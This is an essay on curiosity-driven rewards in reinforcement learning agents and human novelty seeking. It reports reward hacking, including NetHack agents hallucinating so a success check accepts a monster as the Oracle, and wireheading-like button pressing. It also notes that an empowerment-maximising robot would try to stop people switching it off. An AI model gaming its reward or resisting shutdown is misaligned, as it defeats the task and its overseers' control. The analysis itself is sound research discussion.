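At a weight of 5, the model did worse than with no novelty bonus, even though wrong answers never earned the bonus. In a group with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, a correct answer scores +1 after rescaling, while novelty could add up to 5. Making correct answers unusual could therefore raise the reward much more than answering correctly more often. The check also covers only the final result, so a correct solution padded with irrelevant text could count as novel, though the experiments do not show whether this happened.

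### An "intrinsic" reward from a language model's preferences

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) showed the language model Llama 2 pairs of short messages describing events in the game NetHack and asked which it preferred. They trained a reward function to reproduce those preferences, then used it to train a separate agent to play the game. Agents trained on this reward alone scored higher in the game than agents trained directly on the score.

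The researchers call the reward intrinsic, but its main component does not meet Berlyne's criterion because it depends on what a message means, such as that a door has opened, rather than on how the message compares with what the agent expected. This component is closer to advice about how to play, distilled from a model trained on human writing.

The unintended behaviour appeared when the researchers combined this reward with a task reward for finding the Oracle, a character in the dungeon. Agents learned to make themselves hallucinate, which in NetHack makes monsters look like other characters. The program that checked for success then accepted a monster that looked like the Oracle. The researchers call this "misalignment by composition", because neither reward had produced such behaviour separately. The agents earned the task reward without completing the task the researchers had described,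 so a declared task reward can be a proxy too.

### When there is no task reward

In all these systems, someone has specified a task, and a curiosity bonus counts as harmful if it makes the agent worse at that task. Agents trained on curiosity alone, like those Burda and colleagues studied in 54 environments, have no task reward to provide this standard.

The repairs do not work without a task reward. If the task reward is zero everywhere, every policy is equally good at the task. Forbes and colleagues' method of taking back the curiosity bonus would then reduce every policy's total reward to zero, so training would have no reason to favour one policy over another. By Lidayan and colleagues' definition, no information would have any value, whether it was a map of the maze or the pictures on the television.

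## People drawn to a random part of an environment

People may be more prone to getting stuck on noise when, like the agent in the maze, they can change the channel. Researchers have long believed that people do not get stuck the way curious agents can, and someone who turns on a television and finds static soon does something else. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, gave people buttons that brought up random pictures and measured how much time they spent pressing them.

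### Fifty random images beside a route

The experiment built on a smaller one in *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), which asked 12 people to find a goal image by clicking on discs below other images. Each disc always led to the same next image. Nothing told the participants whether they were getting closer, but they reached the goal in 118 clicks on average, while someone clicking at random would have needed about 10,000. Wrong clicks kept sending them back to the same few images, so the images they had seen least were usually the ones nearest the goal. A model in which people seek out rarely seen images matched their choices better than models in which people seek surprise or uncertainty.

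Because seeking novelty was also a good way to find the goal in that environment, the 2025 experiment added a part where it did not help. Six images formed a route to a goal, two were traps that led back to the start, and 50 formed the random part. At the fourth image on the route, one disc led to any of the 50 random images with equal probability. From each of those, two discs led to another random image and the third led back to the route. The exit was always the same disc, so that nobody would get lost. Everyone entered the random part at least once, because the program attached it to whichever disc a participant clicked first at the fourth image.

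The researchers recruited 63 people through a Swiss university and asked each to reach a goal five times. They showed participants three goal images, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and told them that each visit to a goal would earn its value. Participants were almost certain to reach only one goal, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in a hundred million. The program randomly chose which of the three images each participant would find there. After exclusions, 21 people had a 2-franc goal, 19 a 3-franc goal and 17 a 4-franc goal.

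This assignment varied what the researchers call reward optimism, the expectation of finding something better than the goal already discovered. People who had found 2 francs knew that two better goals existed, while those who had found 4 francs knew there was nothing better to find.

### How long people kept exploring

Before anyone had found a goal, participants learned to avoid the traps and moved towards the random part. The share of time they spent there rose by an estimated 7 to 20 percentage points between the first and second halves of the first search.

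From then on, participants could go straight back to the goal they knew. The less the goal was worth, the longer they took to return and the more of their time they spent in the random part. The correlation between the goal's value and that share of time was somewhere between −0.70 and −0.32. People with the 2-franc goal showed no sign of losing interest over the four remaining searches. The evidence for this is moderate, as the data were 3.7 times as likely if search length was unrelated to search number as if the two were related. Some people with the 4-franc goal also kept visiting the random part, where they had no money to gain.

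They might have forgotten the way, so the researchers asked everyone to draw a map at the end. Of the 57 participants, 30 drew the entire path from the traps to the last image before the goal. The sheet also included one of the 50 random images, and 28% of participants connected it to the fourth image on the route. Half of these people had never made that move, so they had apparently understood that the random disc could lead to any of the random images.

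The 4-franc group's maps scored lower, averaging about 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.56 for the 2-franc group, so some of their visits to the random part may have been wrong turns. But the researchers had also excluded three of the original 20 people in the 4-franc group for taking more than three times as many clicks as the group's average, which they took as a sign of inattention. If those three were exploring because they liked it, excluding them understates the attraction of the random part.

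Some further searching made sense for people whose goal was worth less than 4 francs. Suppose a participant thinks that the 4-franc image may be hidden in the random part and is as likely to turn up as any other image there. The chance of not having seen it would still be 14% after 100 random moves, and 2% after 200. Modirshanechi and colleagues accept that continuing to search was economically rational, but conclude that people explored the random part too much. Whether a given amount of searching was excessive depends on what the participants believed. Someone who correctly suspected that the better goals were far rarer than the other images would have been mistaken only in looking for them in the random part.

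### What each motive predicts for someone who knows

The researchers compared three possible motives, each expressed as an intrinsic reward: surprise, measured as surprisal; information gain about where each action leads; and novelty. They defined novelty as −log p(s), where p(s) is the share of visits so far that went to image s.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between novelty and surprise with a refrigerator taken away for repair. If you knew it would be gone, the kitchen without it is novel but not surprising.

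Suppose a participant knows that the random disc gives each of the 50 images an equal chance. She has made 400 moves, half of them to random images, so she has seen each random image about four times and each of the other eight images about 25 times. The table gives her reward, in bits, for the next move.

| Motive | Move to a random image | Predictable move to an ordinary image |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 6.6 | 4 |
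| Surprise | 5.6 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 |

After 4,000 moves in the same proportions, all six numbers would be the same. A participant motivated by information gain therefore has no reason to enter the random part once she understands it. One motivated by surprise always has a reason to stay there. One motivated by novelty also keeps going back, because the random part has so many images that she sees each one only rarely. If she visited all 58 images equally often, she would spend 86% of her time in the random part.

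The study measures novelty by comparing images with one another, so the measure has no built-in tendency to fade. A count-based bonus of 1/√N, by contrast, would fall from 0.5 to about 0.16 for a random image between the 400th move and the 4,000th.

Novelty and surprise both predict lasting attraction to the random part, but only novelty also predicts attraction to the route to the goal. After the first search, a participant may have seen the images just before the goal only a few times, so they are still novel to her even though she knows exactly how to reach them. The same route offers no surprise because she can predict it.

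### Fitting the models to people's clicks

Each of the first three models estimated how much money and how much intrinsic reward an action would eventually bring. A weighted sum of the two determined how likely the model was to choose each disc. The weights were adjustable and could differ between the three groups, so the models could explore less when the known goal was worth more. A fourth model had no intrinsic reward but could start with high estimates for untried actions.

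The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. Novelty seeking best explained most people's choices in all three groups, followed by information gain. The novelty-seeking model predicted just over 40% of clicks in the first search and over 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers also generated artificial participants from each model and, using the same comparison, correctly identified which model had produced them.

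In an earlier poster, *Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2023) made predictions before they had data by simulating 500 agents for each pure motive. They then compared these agents with 21 people and reported that both the people and the novelty-seeking agents were persistently attracted to randomness.

The case against information gain is weaker than it may seem because the table describes someone who already understands the random part. The environment contains 101 random disc-and-image combinations, each with about 50 possible outcomes. A learner that studied each combination separately would keep gaining a little information for thousands of moves, while a person who realised that they all work alike would have much less to learn. The ranking of the models therefore depends on both how they learn and what rewards them. Modirshanechi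 and colleagues say their models, which have up to 27 adjustable parameters, are better suited to summarising data than to serving as theories of thought.

### A new picture is worth four pence

Earlier work had found a preference for novelty in a much simpler task. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (2008), Wittmann, Daw and colleagues asked 15 people in a brain scanner to choose repeatedly among four landscape photographs. Each photograph had a fixed but unknown chance of paying £1, and after about 20 rounds another one replaced it. The participants had seen half of the photographs beforehand, without payments. Familiar and unfamiliar photographs paid equally well on average, and their payoffs were equally uncertain when they were introduced.

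The researchers inferred from people's choices how much they expected each newly introduced photograph to pay. The estimates averaged £0.41 for unfamiliar photographs and £0.37 for familiar ones, a novelty premium of about 4 pence. Participants took home a fifth of their winnings, so the premium was worth less than a penny to them. The premium varied between people, from 53% above the value of a familiar photograph to 17% below it. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in processing rewards, tracked the novelty premium as well as ordinary winnings.

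Wittmann and colleagues suggest that people use novelty as a substitute for uncertainty, because unfamiliar things are usually uncertain. The shortcut fails when novelty is a poor guide to uncertainty, as when a manufacturer puts an old product in new packaging. Engineers who use visit counts take a similar shortcut.

People may also value something new because they expect it to be good. Gershman and Niv (2015), in *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, treat the value of an untried option as a generalisation from options a person has already tried. Someone who has eaten well at five restaurants on a street has good reason to expect a decent meal at the sixth. On this account, people can prefer the new without any separate reward for novelty. That does not easily explain the 4 pence, since both sets of photographs paid equally well, but it could explain part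 of the searching in the Swiss experiment, where participants knew that better goals existed.

### Turning away from what cannot be learned

In other experiments, people have behaved the way a learning-progress reward is meant to make agents behave. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. In three families, the food preferences followed rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the program chose the preferred food at random every time, so there was nothing to learn.

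After 15 practice rounds with each family, players made 250 free choices. The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other group could play however they liked. Everyone received $1 regardless of performance.

| Family | Told to learn (% of choices) | Free to play (% of choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 20.6 | 33.0 |
| Middle | 19.3 | 21.4 |
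| Hardest learnable | 23.2 | 22.2 |
| Random | 36.9 | 23.4 |

People who were trying to learn spent more time on the random family than on any other. They had reason to think they could learn it and were still making mistakes, so extra practice seemed sensible. The free players spent close to a quarter of their time on it, so they neither favored nor avoided it.

The evidence for learning progress comes from differences between individuals. Ten and colleagues modelled each person's choices using the recent success rate for each family and the change in that rate over the last 15 guesses. For over 70% of people, a model with both quantities fitted better than a model with either alone. Among those who favoured hard families, people guided mainly by progress spent less time on the random family than people guided mainly by errors, and more of them mastered all three learnable families (64%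 compared with 35%).

However, the average weight on progress was small (0.08 for free players and 0.06 for the others), and individual weights varied so much, with a standard deviation of about 0.64, that some people's choices must have leaned away from progress. Progress is also hard to judge from so few guesses. If the 15 guesses on the random family are split into seven and eight, luck alone typically produces a difference of about 26 percentage points between the two parts, which a player could easily mistake for improvement.

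In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds played a hiding game and tended to choose characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress. The same child can therefore be drawn to novelty and sensitive to progress, and an environment like the Swiss one, where novelty never runs out, may bring out mainly the attraction to novelty.

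Infants also turn away from some kinds of unpredictability. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of animated boxes. Each box opened repeatedly, and the probability that it revealed a toy differed between boxes. The researchers calculated the surprisal of each event from what the infant had already seen of that box, and recorded when the infant looked away for at least a second. Infants were most likely to look away at very predictable or very surprising events, and least likely at events with a surprisal of about 1.25 bits.

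The effect was small with one box but considerably larger in a second experiment, where 30 infants watched three boxes with a toy in each. Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants avoid spending effort on things that are already familiar or too complex to take in.

A preference for moderate surprise is only a partial defence against noise. A box that reveals its toy half the time, at random, provides about 1 bit per event indefinitely, which is close to the level that held infants' attention best. Each random draw from the 50 images in the Swiss experiment provides 5.6 bits. The preference would steer an infant away from the images but not from the box, although the infant can learn nothing more from either once it knows the odds. A true learning-progress reward would fade for both.

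*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that adults too avoid uncertainty when it is especially high, although they approach it up to a point. *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* argues that the structure of the environment determines whether highly or moderately uncertain things attract people. If so, the Swiss result is evidence about one kind of environment, and people might ignore an equally random place in another kind.

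### How people and agents leave the noise

Participants in the Swiss experiment were drawn to the random part without getting trapped there. Of the 63 recruits, 61 reached a goal all five times. Leaving was easy, since someone clicking at random would have found the exit after three clicks on average. The only penalty for staying was lost time. The participants were also looking for money, and Modirshanechi and colleagues caution that people may explore differently when no reward is at stake. The researchers compare the behaviour to scrolling endlessly through videos on social media, although a new video may be worth watching and the random images had no content beyond being different.

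People can leave a random part of an environment because their curiosity has been satisfied. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* (Meng and Cui, 2026) describes human curiosity as something that new information gradually satisfies, in contrast to artificial rewards that keep growing with the size of the error unless an engineer limits them. The infants fit this description fairly well, since they watched a single box for a full minute in only 2.4% of trials. The adults with a 2-franc goal do not, because their searches did not get shorter. The closest artificial equivalent to this gradual satisfaction is the fading of a count-based bonus.

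People can also leave because they change their minds about what there is to find. The random part was identical for everyone, but those who knew that no better goal existed spent less time in it. However, they may have gone back sooner because their goal was worth 4 francs rather than 2. An agent with a fixed novelty bonus and no beliefs about undiscovered goals would also return sooner for the larger reward. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving everyone a 2-franc goal and telling only half of them that better ones exist.

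According to research reviewed in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, people's curiosity depends partly on whether they think they will learn something by exploring further. Someone who recognises static can therefore lose interest within seconds. Agents with noise subtraction or a learned critic also estimate what is left to learn, but a programmer has to build in the correction, and the agent needs many examples before the estimate is useful. With people, a few words can improve or worsen the estimate. In the monster game, two extra sentences of instructions raised the share of time spent on the random family from 23% to 37%.

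People may sometimes leave a noisy option simply because they switch options often, without making any judgement about the noise. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* (Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 people with neural networks on a task with four options whose payoffs drifted over time. People switched options on 29% of trials and the networks on 13% to 15%, although their overall performance was similar.

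Finally, a person may decide to stop exploring while still curious. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that the effort people expect to spend does not affect how curious they are, so effort could change their behaviour without reducing their curiosity. The Swiss experiment cannot show whether its participants decided to stop in this way. The novelty-seeking model that best matched their behaviour has no separate step for deciding to stop. It returns to the goal when the combined value of money and novelty favours that route, much as some agents in the maze eventually learned to walk past the television.

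## Whether the failures show that the motivation is the designer's

Modirshanechi and colleagues concluded that people spent too long among the random images, but it would be odd to infer that those people's curiosity belonged to someone else. The argument that a machine's motivation is its designer's because the machine games its reward relies on roughly the same inference. Whether the inference works better for machines depends partly on how closely the machine cases fit the argument.

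### Seven cases compared

| Case | What earned reward | What the agent or person did | Best policy for that reward? | Standard by which it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pokémon Red* | Screens unlike earlier ones | Stayed near flowers and water | Unknown | Exploring the map, as Whidden intended |
| Television in the maze | Prediction errors, plus 1 at the goal | Learned far more slowly once there was a television | Unknown | Reaching the goal |
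| Skulls in *Montezuma's Revenge* | Rare images, plus the game score | Jumped back and forth over a skull | Unknown | Getting further in the game |
| *Bank Heist* | Prediction errors | Drove in and out of the maze, dropping dynamite | Unknown | Covering the maze (the game score rose) |
| Alarm machine | Surprisal | Kept the display on and skipped the inspection report | Yes, by proof | Finding out what other policies would have revealed |
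| DoorKey with a reset button | Falling needs, plus the task reward | Pressed the button now and then, rarely opened the door | No | The training reward itself, and the task |
| Fifty random images | Money and, apparently, novelty | Kept going back to the images | Unknown | The researchers' view of how much searching made sense |

The argument depends on a policy that scores well on the reward and fails only by some other standard. The alarm machine is the only example with a proof of this, but nobody trained an agent on it. The DoorKey experiments include trained agents and a full comparison, but those agents scored badly on the reward itself.

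Metoyer points out that the television experiment has nothing like the ceiling, the sampled layouts or the penalty for each press that support this diagnosis.

Measuring the average bonus for one channel change would have helped there. Suppose the goal is 50 steps away, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.99. At the start, the goal is worth about 0.6, while changing channels forever is worth 100 times the average bonus for one change. Ignoring any bonus from surprises on the way to the goal, watching television is the better policy if the average bonus is above about 0.006. For the slow learners in the maze, it could have been above or below that.

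The standards in the last column also differ from row to row. In *Pokémon*, "the agent failed to explore" means that it stayed in one town. In *Bank Heist* it means that the agent crossed too few pixels, and on the alarm machine it means that the agent threw away an answer. Whether anything went wrong in *Bank Heist* depends on which of two reasonable standards one uses.

### What the repairs imply about the proxy claim

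A reward for prediction error does not measure learning. An agent that collects this reward by watching static is doing what its training favours, so calling this a failure requires a standard from outside the reward, which engineers have always had. When Schmidhuber worked out that his first reward would favour noise, he kept his original goal and proposed rewarding reductions in prediction error instead.

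Later repairs made the standard more explicit. Mavor-Parker and colleagues counted only error beyond the expected noise. *Curiosity-Critic* starts from improvement across everything the agent has seen, and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* also addresses what the agent could work out about actions it never took.

People usually revise an incentive like this when they are using it to get something else. Suppose a library wants a girl to read better, so it pays her for every book she finishes. She picks picture books, so the library pays by the page. She picks large print, so it pays by the word, and after that by the number of questions she can answer about the story.

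The repairs are good evidence that the abandoned formulas were proxies. They are better evidence than any one agent stuck at a screen, because a stuck agent shows only that two standards conflict, while the engineer's repair shows which one she cared about.

The standard behind the repairs need not be merely a preference of engineers. Early thermometers gave different readings, and their makers kept improving them to meet a standard that the old instruments did not meet, but the makers did not invent temperature to suit themselves.

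Learning may be like temperature in this respect. Once someone knows that a coin is fair, she can learn nothing more about the coin from another toss, whatever she wants. Oudeyer's robot is a physical example. It could not control some things around it, including a second robot that moved. Trying to control the second robot brings no improvement, so a rule that favours the goals with the fastest improvement gives the learner no reason to persist. The engineer in the example wanted the ball to move, but the rule took no account of that.

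If the repairs are converging on something that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, they should agree with one another. They do agree about static, to which learning progress, noise subtraction and information gain all assign a value of zero in their ideal forms.

They agree much less about what the agent should do instead. Compression progress rewards the agent for cracking pseudorandom keys, which hardly anyone would want it to do. The critic in *Curiosity-Critic* treats anything its own model is too small to learn as unlearnable. When the agent can read only one of two bits, the constructed exploration score needs weights set by the researchers to choose between them.

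So a principled idea of learning can rule out the television, but it does not determine which of the learnable things matter. That has to come from a task, a designer's weights or, in animals, a history of selection. Oudeyer asks how exploration could have evolved at all, since it takes time and energy and at first sight brings no food or mates. He answers that when resources are hard to find, the main problem is discovering the first few, and wide exploration helps with that. On this account, an animal's curiosity also serves a further end.

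Whether a reward is a proxy doesn't depend on whether anyone can exploit it. Engineers who had fixed every exploit would probably still be rewarding learning because they wanted useful robots. An artist who wanted a machine that seeks out static could use Schmidhuber's first reward without fixing it, and for her it would not be a proxy for anything else.

### How little an exploit says about authorship

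Researchers designed the constructed exploration score with help from AI assistants, and it never ranks a strictly worse explorer above a better one. In the Swiss experiment, a set of random images was enough to exploit people's attraction to novelty, which no engineer designed. A designed reward can therefore resist an exploit that works on an undesigned motive.

Exploitability can still be evidence that a motivation is the designer's, despite two counterexamples. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more common exploits are among rewards that engineers wrote than among other motives.

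Suppose engineers wrote 100 of 200 motives, and that 95 of the engineered motives and 85 of the others are exploitable somewhere. Of the 180 exploitable motives, 95 are engineered, so finding an exploit in a randomly chosen motive raises the probability that an engineer wrote it from 50% to 53%. The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions.

| Exploitable if engineered | Exploitable if not | Probability of an engineer, given an exploit |
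|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 53% |
| 99% | 98% | 50.3% |
| 95% | 30% | 76% |

These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Skalse and colleagues' theorem points towards the middle row, because it implies that almost any two differing standards are a hackable pair, whoever wrote them. An exploit would be strong evidence that the motivation is the designer's only if something like the bottom row were true, where most motives that nobody engineered are safe from exploitation. The random images and the success of calorie-free sweeteners are evidence against that.

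For an artificial agent, this inference is unnecessary because the source code shows where the reward came from. If reading the code raised the probability that the reward came from an engineer to 99.9%, then learning that the agent got stuck at a television would raise it to about 99.91% on the assumptions in the top row.

The code can also show how much of a reward an engineer wrote. Metoyer chose the four events, the general formula and the fitness measure in the second preprint, but search algorithms set the weights. The reward that CMA-ES found puts its largest weight on dropping an object (0.97), ahead of picking one up (0.63), whereas the best reward from random search slightly penalises dropping things.

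Oudeyer's robot goes further by setting its own goals, such as moving the toy crane in a certain direction. Oudeyer explains that setting a goal formally means defining an internal reward function that scores how well the robot's movements achieve it. The engineers wrote the rule for generating and choosing goals, but the program produced the individual reward functions while it ran. The authorship claim is therefore true of the rule, as it is of every curiosity formula in the table of cases, but it is false of the individual reward functions, or at least needs rewording.

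### Whose values are they?

Concluding that a system's motivation belongs to its designer because the designer created it requires a premise about what makes a motive an agent's own. A well-developed candidate comes from enactive cognitive science, which traces thinking back to the activity by which living things keep themselves alive.

In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) ask how to design a system for which parts of the world matter from its own point of view, not only from that of its designer or an observer. They think giving a program a robot body is not enough, and cite Ezequiel Di Paolo's judgement that even such robots lack "something fundamental".

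In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge connect the objection to a principle that engineers usually follow when building robots, which is that the robot needs some signal of whether an action was good or bad. The principle allows the engineer to set that signal from outside, and Froese and Ziemke argue that values supplied this way cannot give the robot a perspective of its own.

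An organism, by contrast, has to keep acting to stay alive, so food and danger matter to it whether or not anyone else takes an interest. A robot continues to exist even when it does nothing. Froese and Ziemke therefore require an enactive machine to generate its own identity as a system and to regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to the limits within which it can survive. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, likewise bases the identity of a cognitive system on autonomy, which he defines as operational closure, meaning a network of processes that keep one another running.

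By this standard, a maze agent that explored every room would have as little at stake as one that stopped to watch static on the television. If the enactive premise is right, it supports the ownership claim without evidence from the exploits, and the same objection would apply to a curiosity reward with every exploit fixed.

Barto and Singh's work suggests a reply. On their account, evolution selected the parts of an animal's nervous system that produce reward signals, so the animal did not choose them. If a motive had to be chosen to be one's own, a baby's liking for sweet things would not be hers, because she did not decide to like them.

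This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an unchosen motive must belong to someone else. It is weaker against Froese and Ziemke, who do not require the animal to have chosen its motives. They can say that hunger matters to the baby because ignoring it would eventually kill her, and that the maze agent has nothing comparable to lose.

Human curiosity doesn't fit that answer easily, though. Someone who spends an evening on a crossword would survive without it, and her interest still seems to be hers. Some enactive writers have looked for values that depend less directly on staying alive. Di Paolo asks whether habits might count as a higher form of autonomous identity, beyond the organism. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, discuss designing agents with stable, self-sustaining patterns of sensing and acting that could ground values.

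More machines meet the requirement if a self-sustaining pattern is enough. While the maze agent trains, changing the channel earns reward, which strengthens the tendency to change channels, which leads to more changes. By this looser standard, the bad habit is one of the better candidates for a value of the agent's own. An enactivist would presumably answer that the training program sustains the pattern and the agent contributes little.

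In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama argue that an agent fails by its own standard when its goals and ways of acting are not coordinated with one another. Their example is the A-not-B error, in which an infant who has repeatedly found a toy in one place keeps reaching there after watching someone hide it in another. This kind of failure is hard to find in the maze. The program adds the curiosity bonus to the goal reward, so watching television and reaching the goal are competing ways to increase the same total, but neither requires the other.

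Guckelsberger and Salge accept the demand for a value that comes from the agent's own situation and argue that empowerment can meet it. The formula is

E = max I(Sₜ₊₁; Aₜ),

where Aₜ is the agent's action, Sₜ₊₁ is what it senses next, I is the information that one carries about the other, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. Four buttons that each light a different lamp give 2 bits. Four buttons that each bring up a random picture give 0, because the picture does not reveal which button the agent pressed.

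The empowerment formula refers to no task, and it adapts if the robot's body changes. At zero empowerment the robot can no longer affect anything it senses. Guckelsberger and Salge treat this as a kind of death, because the robot cannot recover without outside help. A robot that maintained its empowerment would therefore try to stop people from switching it off. Guckelsberger and Salge admit that empowerment does not itself make a robot's existence precarious, and that being switched off does little immediate harm to most present robots. An engineer would also have to put the formula into the robot, so anyone who objects to a motivation merely because a designer supplied it will object to this one too.

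Empowerment led to poor exploration on the alarm machine. But Guckelsberger and Salge want the agent to keep its ability to affect the world and see the effects, and an agent that held on to the display did well by that standard. A reward can therefore be a comparatively good candidate for an agent's own value even if it is a poor way to get the agent to explore.

### Noticing that an interest has gone wrong

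A person and the agent at the television may differ less in where their curiosity came from than in what they can do about it. A person absorbed in static can notice that watching it is pointless.

Ady and colleagues list five properties of specific curiosity. It drives a person towards one missing piece of information and ends when she has it. She also seeks out things that will make her curious, such as mystery novels, and she can lose her curiosity if something distracts her. The fifth property is coherent long-term learning, which they link to developing lasting preferences for particular topics or kinds of puzzle.

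All this depends on an inostensible concept, Inan's term for something a person knows she does not know. She can think about the answer without having it, so she can plan how to get it. The situation that makes her curious must differ from the one that satisfies her, because if the first had supplied the answer, she would have had no question.

Ady and colleagues describe an experiment in which Polman and colleagues put a trivia question beside a lift, with a note that the answer was in the nearby stairwell. More people took the stairs because they understood that the answer was there. A simple prediction-error agent could earn its bonus just by reading an unfamiliar sign. It would have no reason to prefer the stairs until it had entered the stairwell and found something surprising.

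At the television, the surprising picture itself earns the reward. The agent has no question for a picture to answer, so no picture can satisfy it. Ady and colleagues contrast curiosity with extrinsic rewards such as food, which bring an animal back to the same lever repeatedly. The behaviour of the agent with the remote control looks more like that of the animal at the lever, although the agent's reward is intrinsic by Berlyne's criterion.

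Ady and colleagues found very little research that directly tested whether human curiosity ends when it is satisfied. In one study that did, Wiggin and colleagues showed people a blurred picture, and those who then saw the clear version reported less curiosity than those who did not.

Some agents come closer than the maze agent to asking a question and getting an answer. An information-gain agent at the alarm machine presses the inspection button, learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then has no reason to press it again. But this resembles asking a question only because the researchers gave the agent the list of possible worlds in advance.

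Even an agent with all five properties might not notice a misdirected interest. Fastrich and Murayama found that people were more likely to be curious about a trivia question if they had been curious about the one before it, whether or not they had received the answer. Each instance of curiosity can end when it should and still be followed by another, so a serial with a cliffhanger in every episode could keep someone watching for years.

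A better candidate for the missing ability comes from a theory that Ady and colleagues survey. Pekrun, like Peterson and Cohen, holds that people become curious only if they have some sense that they can close the gap in their knowledge. Noise subtraction and the learned critic build a narrow version of this into a machine, but neither lets the agent judge whether an error it can remove is worth the time. A person can make that judgment, for example by deciding not to learn every capital city in the world even though she could.

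This ability may explain why the agent's curiosity seems less its own than a person's does, but requiring it for ownership is too strict. Infants of eight months presumably cannot review their interests, and hardly anyone would say that an infant's curiosity belongs to someone else. Adults do not always meet the requirement either. In the Swiss experiment, some participants had apparently worked out how the random disc behaved, and people in general kept going back to it.

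Ady and colleagues also built a simple grid-world agent with these properties and removed them one at a time to see how its behaviour changed. Three of the properties were enough to make it behave like a reader who returns to a good bookshop. Researchers wrote those properties into the program, so anyone who thinks that they, or an added ability to correct mistakes, would make the curiosity the agent's own has to accept that a designed motive can belong to the agent. On that view, the fact that someone designed a motive does not show that it is the designer's.

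### Does the agent want the reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the assumption made so far that the reward is a guide to the agent's goals. The argument applies to agents trained with model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which use reward to adjust the policy after the agent has acted. Whatever led to the reward becomes more likely to happen again, even if it involved no thought about reward. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to see how much of the usual reasoning still holds.

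Turner's example is an agent that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin. If the room was blue, a blue wall was present whenever the agent earned reward, but few people would expect the agent to end up wanting blue walls. Selection for reward is equally selection for anything that reliably goes with it, so the agent's history of reward is not enough to show that it will want reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward.

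In the maze, an agent trained beside a television might have acquired a tendency to seek surprise, to approach flickering rectangles, or to press one particular button. All three would look the same in training. An experimenter could tell them apart by stopping the training and letting the agent choose between a floor tile that makes unpredictable sounds and the old television, now showing a short film that the agent's model predicts perfectly. An agent that went to the television would be repeating what training had strengthened, even though the television no longer offered any surprise. Pathak and colleagues' *Mario* agent did something similar when it carried its skills into a new level without further training.

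Metoyer's second preprint gives a reason for caution about inferring motives from reward totals. Agents with the reset button collected nearly the maximum from the searched reward. Metoyer had decided in advance to call the result "wireheading-like" (wireheading is tampering with one's own reward) if they learned clearly less than agents given only the task reward and typically pressed the button more than once per episode. The agents met both conditions.

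But in the last tenth of training, the agents pressed the button on only 7.9% of steps, little more than half the rate of an agent choosing at random. Their choices were still fairly close to random. They had pressed it more often earlier, so it had probably attracted them somewhat, but by the end they showed no sign of a settled preference for it. Metoyer calls the pressing criterion weak for this reason. The policies in the first preprint also stayed close to random, even though they received the levels of the needs as an input and so could have learned to act on them.

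Turner's objection does not apply to every agent. He grants that value iteration, a method that works out the value of every state, would, if run to completion, send an agent across the world for a large enough reward. The simulated bird chose whichever action its model predicted would earn the most reward, and the idealised agents at the alarm machine are maximisers by definition. In those cases, the reward is fairly literally the agent's target. According to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern thinks this is true of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner describes part of his view as weakly held, and says he had not yet analysed how first training a language model on text would affect his argument.

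For agents like those in DoorKey, the objection weakens the argument. Suppose a designer wants exploration and writes a reward for surprise, and training produces an agent with a habit of pressing the channel button. The designer neither wanted nor wrote that habit. It may not even match the reward, if the agent would keep pressing after the pictures became predictable. The habit is among the hardest of the agent's behaviors to describe as the designer's motivation, but that alone does not make it the agent's own.
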